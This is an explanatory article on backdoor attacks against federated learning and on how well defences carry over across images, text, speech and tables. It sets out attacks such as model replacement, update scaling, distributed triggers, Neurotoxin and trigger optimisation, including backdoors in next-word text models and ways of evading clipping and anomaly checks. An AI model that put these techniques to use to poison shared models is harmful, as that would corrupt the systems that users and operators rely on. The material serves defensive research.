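# Backdoor defences for federated learning and how far they transfer across data modalities

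## Federated learning, backdoors and kinds of data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each participant, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a server, which merges the results into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) developed the method at Google, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phones in mind because their photos and typed text are good training data and also private. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports that by 2021 Google was using it for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for credit risk.

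The server never receives the clients' data, so it cannot check what a client trained on. A malicious client (one that an attacker controls) can exploit this to plant a backdoor, which is a learned rule that makes the model give an output the attacker chose whenever a certain feature, the trigger, appears in the input. On other inputs, the model behaves almost as before. Researchers have proposed many defences, but the US standards institute NIST (2025) observes that most backdoor mitigations, in federated learning and outside it, target image classifiers and triggers with a fixed pattern. Models of text, speech, network traffic and tables are open to the same attack, and a defence tuned on images may or may not protect them.

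### A training round

Training proceeds in rounds. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) breaks a typical round into five steps:

1. The server picks a set of clients. A phone usually qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The server sends these clients the current shared model and a training program.
3. Each client trains the model on its own data.
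4. The clients return their updates, and the server combines them. An update is the difference between the model a client sends back and the model it received; the formula for combining updates is the aggregation rule.
5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model.

According to the survey, a typical round of training on phones uses 50 to 5,000 devices from a population of a million or more, and a full training run takes 500 to 10,000 rounds.

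The standard aggregation rule is plain averaging, or FedAvg. With equal weights it reads

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^{t} + \eta\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Delta_i^{t}, \qquad \Delta_i^{t} = \theta_i^{t} - \theta^{t}.$$

Here $\theta^t$ is the shared model's parameters at the start of round $t$, $K$ is the number of clients in the round, $\theta_i^t$ is client $i$'s parameters after local training, and $\Delta_i^t$ is that client's update. The server's learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the shared model moves toward the average of the clients' models, which replaces it when $\eta = 1$.

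The formula doesn't limit the size of an update, so one malicious client can cancel the updates of several honest ones. For example, if nine honest clients each submit an update of +0.02 to some parameter and a tenth, malicious client submits −0.18, the average is zero.

McMahan and colleagues originally weighted each client by the size of its dataset. In *BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) weight clients equally because a malicious client could overstate the size of its dataset to gain influence. They also found that published attacks differ in how they weight clients, so two papers that report results "under FedAvg" may have tested different rules.

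Some systems have no server at all. In decentralised federated learning each participant, or node, trains locally, exchanges models with its neighbours in a network and aggregates what it receives. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *CACTUS*, write the step as

$$\theta_i^{t+1} = A_i\left(\{\theta_j^{t+1/2} : j \in \mathcal{N}_i \cup \{i\}\}\right),$$

where $\theta_j^{t+1/2}$ is node $j$'s model after local training, $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of node $i$'s neighbours and $A_i$ is the aggregation rule that node $i$ applies. There is then no single shared model to inspect, and a backdoor has to spread from node to node.

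### Clients whose data differ

Data is IID (independent and identically distributed) when every sample is drawn independently from the same distribution. Clients' datasets rarely meet this condition. One person photographs dogs and another photographs receipts, so their honest updates point in different directions. Non-IID data complicates training and causes even more trouble for defence, because an unusual update may come from an attacker or from an honest client with unusual data.

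Most experiments simulate the differences by dividing up a public dataset. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, gave the method its common form. For each client they draw a vector of class proportions $q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$, where $p$ holds the overall class proportions and Dir is the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of proportions that add up to one. Raising $\alpha$ makes the clients more alike, from a single class each as $\alpha$ approaches zero to the overall mix for every client as $\alpha$ grows without limit. They split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 training images each. With five clients per round, FedAvg's accuracy fell to around 35% as $\alpha$ shrank, compared with 86% for a model trained on the pooled data.

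Researchers disagree on which values of $\alpha$ count as hard. *DOPA* (2025), a paper on backdoor attacks, treats 0.9 as mild and 0.1 as extreme, while *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) calls 0.5 severe. The method also requires class labels, so the LoRA paper had to use question type in place of class for a collection of mathematics questions with written answers.

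Other datasets are naturally divided by the person who produced the data. *LEAF* (Caldas, Duddu and colleagues, 2018) assembled several, including FEMNIST, which holds handwritten characters from 3,550 writers with about 227 samples each, and Sentiment140, which holds tweets from 660,120 users who average 2.4 each. Its Reddit data has an average of 34 comments per user with a standard deviation of 63, so a few people write a great deal and most write little. In a Dirichlet split of the kind Hsu and colleagues used, by contrast, every client has the same number of images and only the class proportions vary.

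How clients' data differ matters as well as how much. McMahan and colleagues trained a digit recogniser to 99% accuracy in 20 rounds when they shuffled the images among clients, but needed 229 rounds when most clients held only two digits. With the same local training settings, a model of Shakespeare's text took 192 rounds on shuffled lines and 41 when each client held the lines of one speaking role. They suspected that the roles with very many lines made local training unusually productive. Because the naturally non-IID data was easier to train on in this case, a defence's results on skewed CIFAR-10 are weak evidence of how it will behave on text divided by author.

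### Backdoors and how to measure them

An attacker can poison a model to lower its accuracy on all inputs. NIST calls this availability poisoning and notes that ordinary performance monitoring usually reveals it. Shejwalkar and colleagues are less sure, because operators who have never seen their model reach 85% accuracy will not notice that an attack is keeping it a few points lower. Monitoring accuracy does not reveal a backdoor, because the attacker also wants the model to stay accurate on ordinary inputs. A defence that keeps accuracy up may therefore have done nothing about the backdoor.

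Some triggers require the attacker to alter the input, for instance by adding a patch of pixels. Others already occur in the world. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird. These are called semantic backdoors, and an unaltered photograph can activate them.

Two numbers describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, trigger-free test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output:

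$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs, not of class } y^*, \text{ that the model assigns to } y^*}{\text{all triggered inputs not of class } y^*},$$

where $y^*$ is the target class, the one the attacker wants.

In an invented example, a test set has 100 photographs, ten from each of ten classes, and the target class is "bird". The model classifies 90 of the 100 untouched photographs correctly, so clean accuracy is 90%. The tester then adds the trigger to the 90 photographs that do not show birds, and the model labels 63 of them "bird". The ASR is 63/90, or 70%.

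The ten real birds are excluded because "bird" is the right answer for them, with or without the trigger. Including them would do little harm in this example, but the distortion grows as the number of classes falls. Suppose a binary classifier of film reviews has no backdoor and 90% accuracy on each class, and is tested on 100 positive and 100 negative reviews with "positive" as the supposed target. If the trigger changes nothing, the model calls 10 of the negative reviews positive, which gives an ASR of 10%. Including the positive reviews, 90 of which it correctly calls positive, raises the figure to 100/200, so a perfect defence would appear to leave an ASR of 50%. This mistake can therefore create a difference between image and text results that no attack produced. Even the correct 10% is only the model's ordinary error, so a fair comparison also needs the ASR from a run without an attack.

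Feng and Stiller measure attack success rate (ASR) only on non-target inputs and average it over the honest nodes. *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (2023) averages ASR over all participants, which may include the attacker's own nodes, where the backdoor is presumably strongest.

### What the attacker controls and what the server sees

In the usual threat model, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues set out, the attacker has complete control of one or more clients. It chooses their training data, changes the training procedure, edits the resulting parameters before submission and can adjust each of these from round to round. It does not control the aggregation rule or the honest clients. A weaker attacker can only tamper with a client's training data, and the client's normal software then computes the update.

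A malicious client receives the current shared model whenever the server selects that client, so the attacker knows the model's parameters. Papers differ on whether the attacker also knows the defence. Dao and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the aggregation rule, while Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the attacker does. The second assumption is safer for judging a defence because it allows for adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

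Dao and colleagues assume an honest server that can read every client's update but has no clean data for checking the model. Reading individual updates weakens privacy, because updates leak information about the training data. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, reveals only the combined result, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that it also prevents the server from spotting an abnormal update or tracing it to a client. Any defence that compares individual updates therefore has to give up secure aggregation or find a substitute for it.

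Experiments depart furthest from practice in the share of clients they make malicious. Dao and colleagues use 10%, and Feng and Stiller make three of ten nodes malicious in their main comparison. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider at most 0.1% realistic for attackers who only corrupt data, and 0.01% for those who break into devices and rewrite updates. An attacker would need 250 million phones to control a quarter of Gboard's roughly one billion installations. These estimates come from a study of attacks on accuracy, but hijacking a phone is just as hard when the aim is to plant a backdoor.

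If 10% of clients are malicious and ten take part in each round, the server receives one malicious update per round on average. At 0.01% and a hundred clients per round, it receives one about every hundred rounds. Even at that share, Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached 50% ASR on a word predictor, with 8 malicious clients out of 80,000. High shares are more plausible in a group of ten hospitals, where a single malicious member makes up 10%, although Shejwalkar and colleagues think contracts and professionally maintained software make such an attack unlikely.

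### What changes with the kind of data

A modality is a kind of input data. Changing the modality changes several things at once, as the following table shows. The examples of speech, tabular data and three-way text classification come from Feng and Stiller, who ran the same attack on all three and on photographs of faces.

| Modality | Usual model | Possible outputs | How honest clients differ | Example of a trigger |
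|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images: grids of pixel values | Convolutional network | 10 in CIFAR-10, 62 in FEMNIST | Subjects, handwriting | A pixel patch; sunglasses on a face |
| Text to classify: sequences of words | Transformer | 2 or 3 | Vocabulary, topics | An added phrase about a source |
| Text to continue | Recurrent network or transformer | 10,000 words or more | Personal phrasing | The opening of a sentence |
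| Speech: sound over time | Convolutional network | A fixed list of keywords | Voices, microphones | A cough |
| Tables: one value per column | Small fully connected network | 9 device states | Devices, institutions | Shifted values in 5 of 31 columns |

An attacker can change a pixel by an amount too small to notice. According to NIST, text triggers are difficult to build partly because words are discrete and the trigger must preserve the sentence's meaning. Network traffic must still work as network traffic after the change.

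The number of outputs affects defences that examine each possible target class in turn, which is practical for ten classes but much harder for 50,000 words. It also affects how much a given drop in clean accuracy matters. McMahan and colleagues used 10.5% as the accuracy goal for their word predictor, which chose among 10,000 words. A defence that lowers accuracy by two percentage points makes little difference to an image classifier at 90%, but would eliminate almost a fifth of that predictor's correct answers.

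Model size also differs. Feng and Stiller's network for tables has about 15,000 parameters, judging by its layer widths, while the standard text and image models in their other experiments have millions. An update has one number per parameter, so a given distance between updates, or a limit on their length, may not mean the same thing for models of such different sizes.

### Three meanings of transfer

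A defence transfers when it keeps its effectiveness as the modality changes, but people can mean quite different things by that.

In the weakest sense, a defence transfers to another modality if it runs there without redesign. Taking the median of each parameter across clients transfers in this sense to any modality, since every update is a list of numbers. A method that searches for a suspicious patch of pixels would have to be redesigned for text.

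A more useful meaning of transfer is that the defence keeps ASR low at the same settings, such as the same limit on the length of an update or the same number of discarded updates. A defence that must be retuned for every dataset is less useful to an operator, who does not know which attack to tune against.

Transfer can also mean that the ranking of defences stays the same, so that the best choice on images is also the best on speech. The ranking can stay the same even when the defences stop working. If defence A allows an ASR of 5% on images and 40% on text, while defence B allows 10% and 50%, A still ranks first but neither defence protects the text model. Defences can also keep working while their ranking changes, for example if A's ASR rises from 5% on images to 9% on text and B's falls from 8% to 6%.

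A defence can perform differently on two datasets for reasons other than modality. In the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 is split artificially among 100 clients, with ten per round, while the Reddit data is split naturally among 83,293 clients, with a hundred per round. If a defence works on one and fails on the other, the cause could be the text, the split, the number of clients or the model. Feng and Stiller remove part of this problem by using ten nodes, IID data, the same share of malicious nodes and 20 rounds in all four of their main comparisons, but the models and triggers still have to differ.

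## How a backdoor gets into the shared model

### Poisoned data

An attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering with nothing but a malicious client's training data. It adds the trigger to some examples, changes their labels to the target class and lets the client train on these together with the untouched examples. (An honest client that unknowingly collected such examples would send a similar update.) Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, write an objective that covers this and most stronger attacks:

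$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_k),y_k\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x'_k),y^*\big)\Big]+\mu\,\lVert\theta-\theta^t\rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model, $\ell$ measures its error, $x_k$ is an ordinary example with label $y_k$, and $x'_k$ is the same example with the trigger. The first term keeps clean accuracy high, and the second trains the model to predict the target class $y^*$ when the trigger is present. The third keeps the malicious client's model close to the shared model $\theta^t$ it received, which makes the update harder to notice. An attacker who controls only the data can use only the first two terms, because the third requires changing the training procedure.

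Poisoning data alone usually works poorly because the server averages the clients' updates. With ten clients in a round, only a tenth of a malicious client's change reaches the shared model, and later updates from honest clients gradually undo it. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues let one client with poisoned data take part in a single round, the client failed to plant a backdoor.

### Model replacement

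Their alternative was to make the update large enough to survive the division. Suppose the attacker controls client $K$ and has already trained a backdoored model $X$, which it wants the server to adopt. Setting the next shared model equal to $X$ in the FedAvg formula gives

$$X=\theta^t+\frac{\eta}{K}\Big(\Delta_K+\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\Delta_i\Big),$$

and solving for the malicious update gives

$$\Delta_K=\frac{K}{\eta}\,(X-\theta^t)-\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\Delta_i\ \approx\ \frac{K}{\eta}\,(X-\theta^t).$$

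The approximation holds when training is nearly complete. By then, honest updates mostly reflect the peculiarities of each client's data, so they point in different directions and roughly cancel out. With $\eta=1$, the attacker multiplies its change by $K$, and the server then divides by $K$, which undoes the multiplication.

Suppose there are ten clients, $\eta=1$, and a parameter is 0.50 in the shared model and 0.53 in the backdoored one. If the honest updates cancel and the attacker sends its change of +0.03 unscaled, the parameter moves to 0.503. If the attacker scales the change to +0.30, the parameter moves to 0.53, the backdoored value. Early in training, the nine honest clients might each send +0.02, and the same attack would move the parameter to 0.548 instead. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack at different stages of training and found that backdoors planted in the first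 rounds faded quickly, while those planted after about 1,000 rounds tended to last.

Their image experiment used CIFAR-10, with 100 clients and ten per round. The server moved the shared model only a tenth of the way toward the clients' average each round, so the multiplier was 100 rather than 10. The backdoor made the model label three kinds of car as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, and cars in front of a striped wall. One malicious client in one round immediately raised the ASR to almost 100% without affecting clean accuracy. When the attacker controlled more clients and could attack repeatedly, controlling 1% of clients was as effective as controlling 20% and only poisoning their data.

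In the experiment behind these figures, only the attacker had training images with the chosen feature, and the test set for each backdoor consisted of 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three photographs. The results establish that the model learned the backdoor, but they are weaker evidence that it would misclassify green cars in general.

The next-word experiment used Reddit posts, divided by user as in the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, and a dictionary of 50,000 words. The attacker chose the opening of a sentence, such as "pasta from Astoria is", and the word the model should suggest next, such as "delicious". With model replacement, eight clients were enough to reach 50% ASR. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give two different figures for how many clients would be needed to match this with poisoned data, 400 in the introduction and 2.5% (about 2,000) in the results. Model replacement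 therefore needed either 50 or 250 times fewer clients.

The image model's ASR fell soon after the attack and then rose again, but the text model's ASR did not dip. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, made up 94% of the text model's parameters, and a client changes only the embeddings of words in its own data. Few honest clients therefore changed the parameters that a rare phrase depends on. Some later attacks on text change only the word embeddings.

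A multiplied update is long, and a server can check for length, but the length needed depends on the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed an update of length 53.3 for the Astoria sentence. Replacing "delicious" with the rarer "palatable" raised this to 89.5, and replacing "is" with the rarer "tastes" lowered it to 26.7. A single length limit could therefore stop one backdoor and let through another on the same model.

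### Training the update to look normal

The paper's second idea, constrain-and-scale, adds the defence to the attacker's training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}=\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+(1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}} .$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the error on both ordinary and triggered examples, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$ increases as the model becomes more anomalous by the defender's measure. That measure might be distance from the shared model, which gives the third term in Fang and Chen's formula, or cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths. The weight $\beta$ balances the strength of the backdoor against how inconspicuous the update is.

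This is an adaptive attack, since the attacker has to know or guess what the server measures. It weakens any defence that assumes a backdoored update looks different from honest ones. The more the honest updates vary, the more easily a backdoored one can pass as honest. In the next-word experiment, honest updates were nearly at right angles to one another, so a backdoored update with its own direction didn't stand out. An attacker with several clients can also divide the enlarged update among them. With five malicious clients out of 100 in a round, each update fell within the normal range of lengths and the ASR was still 50%.

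Model replacement is a single-shot attack, made in one round with an enlarged update. Most later attacks are multi-shot and use ordinary-sized updates over many rounds, so a limit on update size restricts them less.

### Splitting the trigger among clients

The distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which Xie and colleagues published in 2020, splits the trigger among several malicious clients. The trigger is usually four short bars in the corner of an image. Each of four clients trains on one bar, and the attacker later shows the model all four. No client trains on the whole trigger, which seems to threaten any defence that looks for one conspicuous client. Xie and colleagues reported that DBA was stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect than a single attacker using the whole trigger, and it became a standard test for defences.

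Lian, Zeng and Wang (November 2026) showed in *SoK*, a systematisation of this literature, that the comparison between DBA and its baseline was confounded because DBA had four attackers and the baseline had one. None of the nineteen attack studies they examined had compared a split trigger with a complete trigger used by the same attackers. They made that comparison in 875 training runs on image data.

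Lian and colleagues found that adding attackers raised the ASR with every random seed in every setting they measured, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the ASR by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions were equally well tuned. They also recreated DBA's single-shot setting, in which the attackers send enlarged updates one after another, and then ran 100 honest rounds. After those rounds, the split trigger kept 8.5 points more ASR than one attacker who had sent one malicious update, in line with the original claim. However, four attackers with the complete trigger kept 22.8 points more, and one attacker who sent four malicious updates came within 6.1 points of those four. Most of DBA's reported advantage therefore comes from sending four malicious updates instead of one.

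Splitting the trigger can still help, depending on where the pieces are placed. On CIFAR-10, after 100 honest rounds, the split trigger scored 9.6 points lower than the complete one when the bars were close together, but 16.6 points higher when they were in the four corners of the image. This result is less certain than the one about the number of attackers, because the team added the corner runs after seeing its main results and used five seeds per setting.

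Splitting the trigger also makes its individual pieces more effective on their own. In models trained on pieces, the best single piece reached a median of 86% of the full trigger's ASR, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. A defence that removes the full pattern could therefore, in principle, leave a working piece behind. None of the fifteen papers that Lian and colleagues checked had tested for this. Splitting did not, however, make the updates harder to filter. All of this evidence concerns patches on images, so we don't yet know whether it matters how an attacker splits a phrase or a set of table columns.

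### Rare inputs

Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a backdoor triggered by green cars faded sooner than one triggered by striped walls, and suspected that green cars were closer to the data honest clients already had. Edge-case attacks exploit this by using inputs that are real but rare. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, define a set of edge-case examples as one in which every input $x$ has probability $P(x)\le p$, for some small $p$. Their attacks made an image model label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and a text classifier label positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

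Such a backdoor lasts because few honest clients hold the same inputs with correct labels. When Wang and colleagues gave honest clients some of these inputs with correct labels, the attack weakened on all five tasks, although it was still fairly strong when honest clients held half of the inputs. Poisoned data alone could now succeed against plain averaging, although it had failed in the earlier single-round test. On CIFAR-10 this attack tended to produce a large update, so they also tested a version that keeps the malicious client's model within a fixed distance of the shared one.

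Edge-case attacks make it less safe to assume that an unusual update comes from an attacker. In one test, the attacker and ten honest clients all held the same kind of unusual data, Southwest photographs. The server used Krum, a rule that keeps only the update closest to the others. Krum never selected any of the eleven, so it blocked the attacker but also excluded the ten honest clients.

Wang and colleagues also proved that limiting the size of updates cannot rule out backdoors in general. Their theorem covers a common type of fully connected network, under a technical condition on the data. Suppose changes of size at most $\varepsilon$ to the rare inputs are enough to make the existing model give the attacker's outputs. Then a backdoor exists that changes the weights $W_l$ of one layer to $W'_l$, with

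$$\lVert W_l-W'_l\rVert\ \le\ \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho_l},$$

where $|D_{\text{edge}}|$ is the number of rare inputs and $\rho_l$ measures how distinct the examples are inside that layer. The easier the model already is to fool, the smaller the change a backdoor requires. The theorem only shows that suitable weights exist. Local training might not find them, and averaging might destroy them.

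### Parameters that honest clients leave alone

A backdoor fades after the attacker stops because honest clients keep changing the parameters that hold it. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) adds to existing attacks a way to steer the backdoor into parameters that honest clients rarely change. It builds on the observation that a small share of parameters accounts for most of the length of the honest clients' combined update. The attacker uses the previous round to estimate which parameters these are and leaves them out of its own update.

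Zhang and colleagues defined a backdoor's lifespan as, roughly, the number of rounds after the attacker's last one in which the attack success rate stays above 50%. On a next-word model trained on Reddit posts, with a three-word trigger, the ordinary attack had a lifespan of 78 rounds and Neurotoxin 123. With a single common word as the trigger, the lifespans were 32 and 122 rounds. Common words are usually poor triggers because honest clients use them constantly and overwrite the backdoor. Across ten text and image tasks, all with a limit on update length, Zhang and colleagues report that Neurotoxin increased lifespans two- to fivefold in most cases.

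Neurotoxin threatens the defence assumption that honest training will clean the model before anyone uses it. However, honest clients barely disturb the parameters it uses, so random noise from the server disturbs them proportionally more. Noise cut Neurotoxin's lifespan from 70 rounds to 41, and the ordinary attack's from 17 to 13. Neurotoxin's advantage may also depend on the setting. An adaptation that Lian and colleagues tried on images did worse than a plain single attacker, though they caution that it may fall short of the tuned original.

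### Triggers fitted to the current model

The attacks described so far fix the trigger in advance and train the model to respond to it, whereas A3FL and IBA also adjust the trigger to suit the model. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, explains that a fixed trigger often stops working as the shared model changes, so an attacker using A3FL keeps optimising the trigger against the evolving model. According to *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for decentralised federated learning, optimised triggers make both attacks better than Neurotoxin at getting past filters.

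Fang and Chen's attack optimises the trigger, altering its pixels so that the network's first layer responds as differently as possible to an image with the trigger and the same image without it. The theorem from *Attack of the Tails* suggests why this could help an attacker. If the trigger already pushes inputs toward the target class, the weights need to change less. A defence that looks for a fixed pattern or a conspicuous change in the parameters may therefore miss the attack.

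Because words are discrete, an attack of this kind would need a different search method for text.

### What triggers look like

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, describe a trigger as a function $\varphi$ that turns an ordinary input $x$ into a triggered one, $\varphi(x)$. Its form depends on the modality:

- **Images.** The attacker replaces some pixels: $\varphi(x)=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\delta$, where $m$ is 1 at the pixels to change and 0 elsewhere, $\delta$ is the pattern and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.
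- **Tables.** The same formula works, with $m$ marking columns, and the result has to remain a plausible record.
- **Text.** The attacker adds or replaces words. Zhang and colleagues made a film-review classifier answer "negative" whenever a review contained "I watched this 3d movie last weekend".
- **Audio.** The attacker mixes a sound such as a cough into the recording. Its loudness and timing can vary, so the model has to recognise the sound wherever it falls.

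A semantic backdoor, such as the one for green cars, uses a naturally occurring feature as its trigger, so $\varphi$ leaves the input unchanged. Most tests of defences use fixed patterns as triggers instead.

Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, argue that such tests make defences look better than they are. Their attack, SABLE, uses sunglasses as the trigger for a hair-colour classifier and a small blue cap above a stop sign for a traffic-sign classifier. They made the training examples with an image-editing model so that the sunglasses followed the shape and lighting of each face. SABLE's training objective separates triggered from untriggered images inside the network and penalises distance from the shared model. When two of the eight clients were malicious and the server used plain averaging, the ASR was 81.3% for hair colour on one network and 100% for traffic signs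 on another.

These results confirm that natural triggers work, but not that they are harder to stop than patches. The simpler attack reached 77.2% and 96.6%. Both attacks used the same sunglasses and caps, so any difference between them comes from how they train. Testing the claim about patches would require keeping the training the same and changing only the trigger.

It isn't clear whether a natural feature, such as sunglasses, or an added pixel pattern makes the more effective trigger. A defender searching for a strange pattern may overlook sunglasses. But honest clients can also have photographs of people with the right hair colour wearing sunglasses, and training on them would weaken the backdoor. A pixel pattern avoids this problem, but it must work on any image. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried one, they had to train on 20,000 ordinary images to keep the model from classifying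 most inputs as birds.

### Size, direction and persistence

Defences can act on an update's size, on its direction, or on how long a backdoor lasts. The attacks compare as follows.

| Attack | Size of the update | Direction of the update | Persistence after the attacker stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data alone | Not deliberately enlarged | A mixture of the ordinary task and the backdoor | Short, unless the inputs are rare |
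| Model replacement | About $K/\eta$ times the intended change | Same as before enlargement | Long if planted late in training |
| Constrain-and-scale | Kept within the range the defence accepts | Can be kept close to what the defence expects | Depends on how strong a backdoor the penalty allows |
| DBA | Ordinary over many rounds, or enlarged in the single-shot version | Each client's update reflects its own piece | Depends mainly on the number of malicious updates; longer with pieces far apart |
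| Edge-case | Often large with poisoned data alone; the attacker can cap it | Can resemble that of an honest client with unusual data | Long while few honest clients hold such inputs |
| Neurotoxin | Within the server's length limit in the tests | Avoids the parameters that honest clients change most | In most cases two to five times the ordinary lifespan |
| A3FL, IBA | Possibly smaller, since the trigger does part of the work | May shift as the trigger changes | A3FL's trigger adapts so that it still works as the model changes |
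| SABLE | Kept small by a penalty | Avoids the parameters most important for clean accuracy | Unclear, since malicious clients took part in every round |

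## Defences that limit what any update can do

A server can keep every client in the round and limit how far each one can move the shared model. This avoids having to identify malicious clients, which is hard when honest clients differ from one another. However, an attacker who stays within the limit still contributes to the model. Whether the backdoor succeeds depends on how large a change it needs and how many rounds the attacker has in which to make that change.

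### Clipping and noise

Norm clipping counters model replacement by setting a maximum length $M$ for updates. The server measures each update's length (its Euclidean norm) and shrinks any that exceed $M$, without changing their direction:

$$\theta^{t+1}=\theta^t+\frac{\eta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{\Delta_i^t}{\max\left(1,\ \lVert\Delta_i^t\rVert_2/M\right)} .$$

With $M=3$, the server divides an update of length 12 by four and leaves one of length 2 unchanged. One malicious client can then move the shared model by at most $\eta M/K$ per round, which is 0.1 with 30 clients and $\eta=1$. But this limit applies to each round separately, so over 50 rounds the client could move the model by up to 5 if the server selected it in every one and honest clients did nothing to undo the change.

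The server can also add random noise to the average of the clipped updates, drawn separately for each parameter from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\theta^{t+1}=\theta^t+\eta\left(\bar\Delta^t_{\text{clipped}}+\varepsilon^t\right),\qquad \varepsilon^t\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Noise reduces the model's accuracy on its ordinary task and also weakens the backdoor. Honest clients restore the accuracy in the next round of training, but the backdoor stays weakened unless the attacker reinforces it.

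Clipping updates and then adding noise is a technique from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that any one client's participation barely changes the trained model. A strong guarantee would also limit a malicious client, but it usually requires a lot of noise. Weak differential privacy uses much less noise and gives up the strong guarantee.

The right clipping bound depends on how long honest updates typically are, and the right noise level depends on how much noise can be added before clean accuracy falls. Both vary with the data and the model. If the noise added to each parameter has standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise vector for a model with $d$ parameters has length of roughly $\sigma\sqrt d$. With $\sigma=0.001$, that is about 1.1 for an image network with 1.2 million parameters and 0.12 for a tabular-data network with 15,000.

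### Clipping on handwritten digits

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known evidence for clipping with weak noise. The experiments used handwritten digits from 3,383 writers, with each writer as a client holding about 100 images. In each round, 30 clients trained a small convolutional network. The attacker wanted the model to classify 7s as 1s, but only those written by certain people. In the main tests, the attacker had about 300 such images from 30 writers. Unlike in earlier work, honest clients could hold the same kind of images with correct labels.

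Without a defence, the attack's success depended heavily on the share of clients that were malicious, and it weakened once that share fell below 1%. The clipping test used a share of 3.3%, which put one malicious client in every round. Sun and colleagues tested an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knew the clipping bound and trained its model to stay within it.

In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had norms below 2. A bound of 3 mitigated the attack with almost no effect on clean accuracy, while a bound of 5 did not mitigate it. Combining the bound of 5 with added noise weakened the backdoor with little loss of accuracy. The noise level needed to repeat this test is unclear, because the paper's text gives 0.025 as the variance and its figure gives it as the standard deviation. If 0.025 is the variance, the standard deviation is about six times as large. The paper gives no method for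 choosing the bound or the noise level.

Wang and colleagues replied with the edge-case attack, in a paper subtitled "Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning". *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel, 2020) provides a more direct contrast, because it used the same network and a digit dataset also divided among 3,383 writers. Its trigger was a small plus sign that made the model read 1s as 7s. With a bound of 0.5 and added noise, the attack success rate was still 99.2%, even though that bound was no more than a third of the length of a typical honest update and far stricter than the one that had worked a year earlier.

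The difference probably lies in the attack. In the 2019 test, the attacker had one client per round and had to enlarge its update to outweigh 29 others, some of which may have come from clients with correctly labelled 7s. In the later test, 10% of clients were malicious, about three per round, and they sent updates of ordinary length. No honest client had images with plus signs that could train the model against the backdoor. A strict bound shortens honest and malicious updates alike, so it doesn't reduce the attacker's share of the result.

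Noise gave mixed results too. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, Ozdayi and colleagues combined a bound of 6 with their highest noise level. The ASR was 92.3% for the plus sign but 25.4% for a square, so testing only the square would have made the defence look much stronger than it was. Clean accuracy fell from about 93% to 85–86% in both cases.

Honest updates had a length of about 6 on the clothing images and 1.5 to 2 on the digits. A bound of 4 would shorten typical honest updates on clothing, yet allow a malicious client to send an update twice the normal length on digits. If two sets of small grey images need different bounds on the same network, there is little reason to expect one bound to suit both images and text.

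### Median and trimmed mean

The server can also replace the average with a statistic that extreme values affect less. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, which Yin and colleagues proposed for distributed learning in 2018, treat each parameter separately. For parameter $j$, the median rule is

$$\theta_j^{t+1}=\theta_j^t+\eta\,\operatorname{median}\left(\Delta_{1,j}^t,\dots,\Delta_{K,j}^t\right).$$

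The trimmed mean sorts the $K$ values, drops the $b$ smallest and the $b$ largest, and averages the rest:

$$\theta_j^{t+1}=\theta_j^t+\frac{\eta}{K-2b}\sum_{k=b+1}^{K-b}\Delta_{(k),j}^t ,$$

where $\Delta_{(k),j}^t$ is the $k$-th smallest value. Both rules take only the clients' updates as input, but for the trimmed mean the operator also has to choose $b$.

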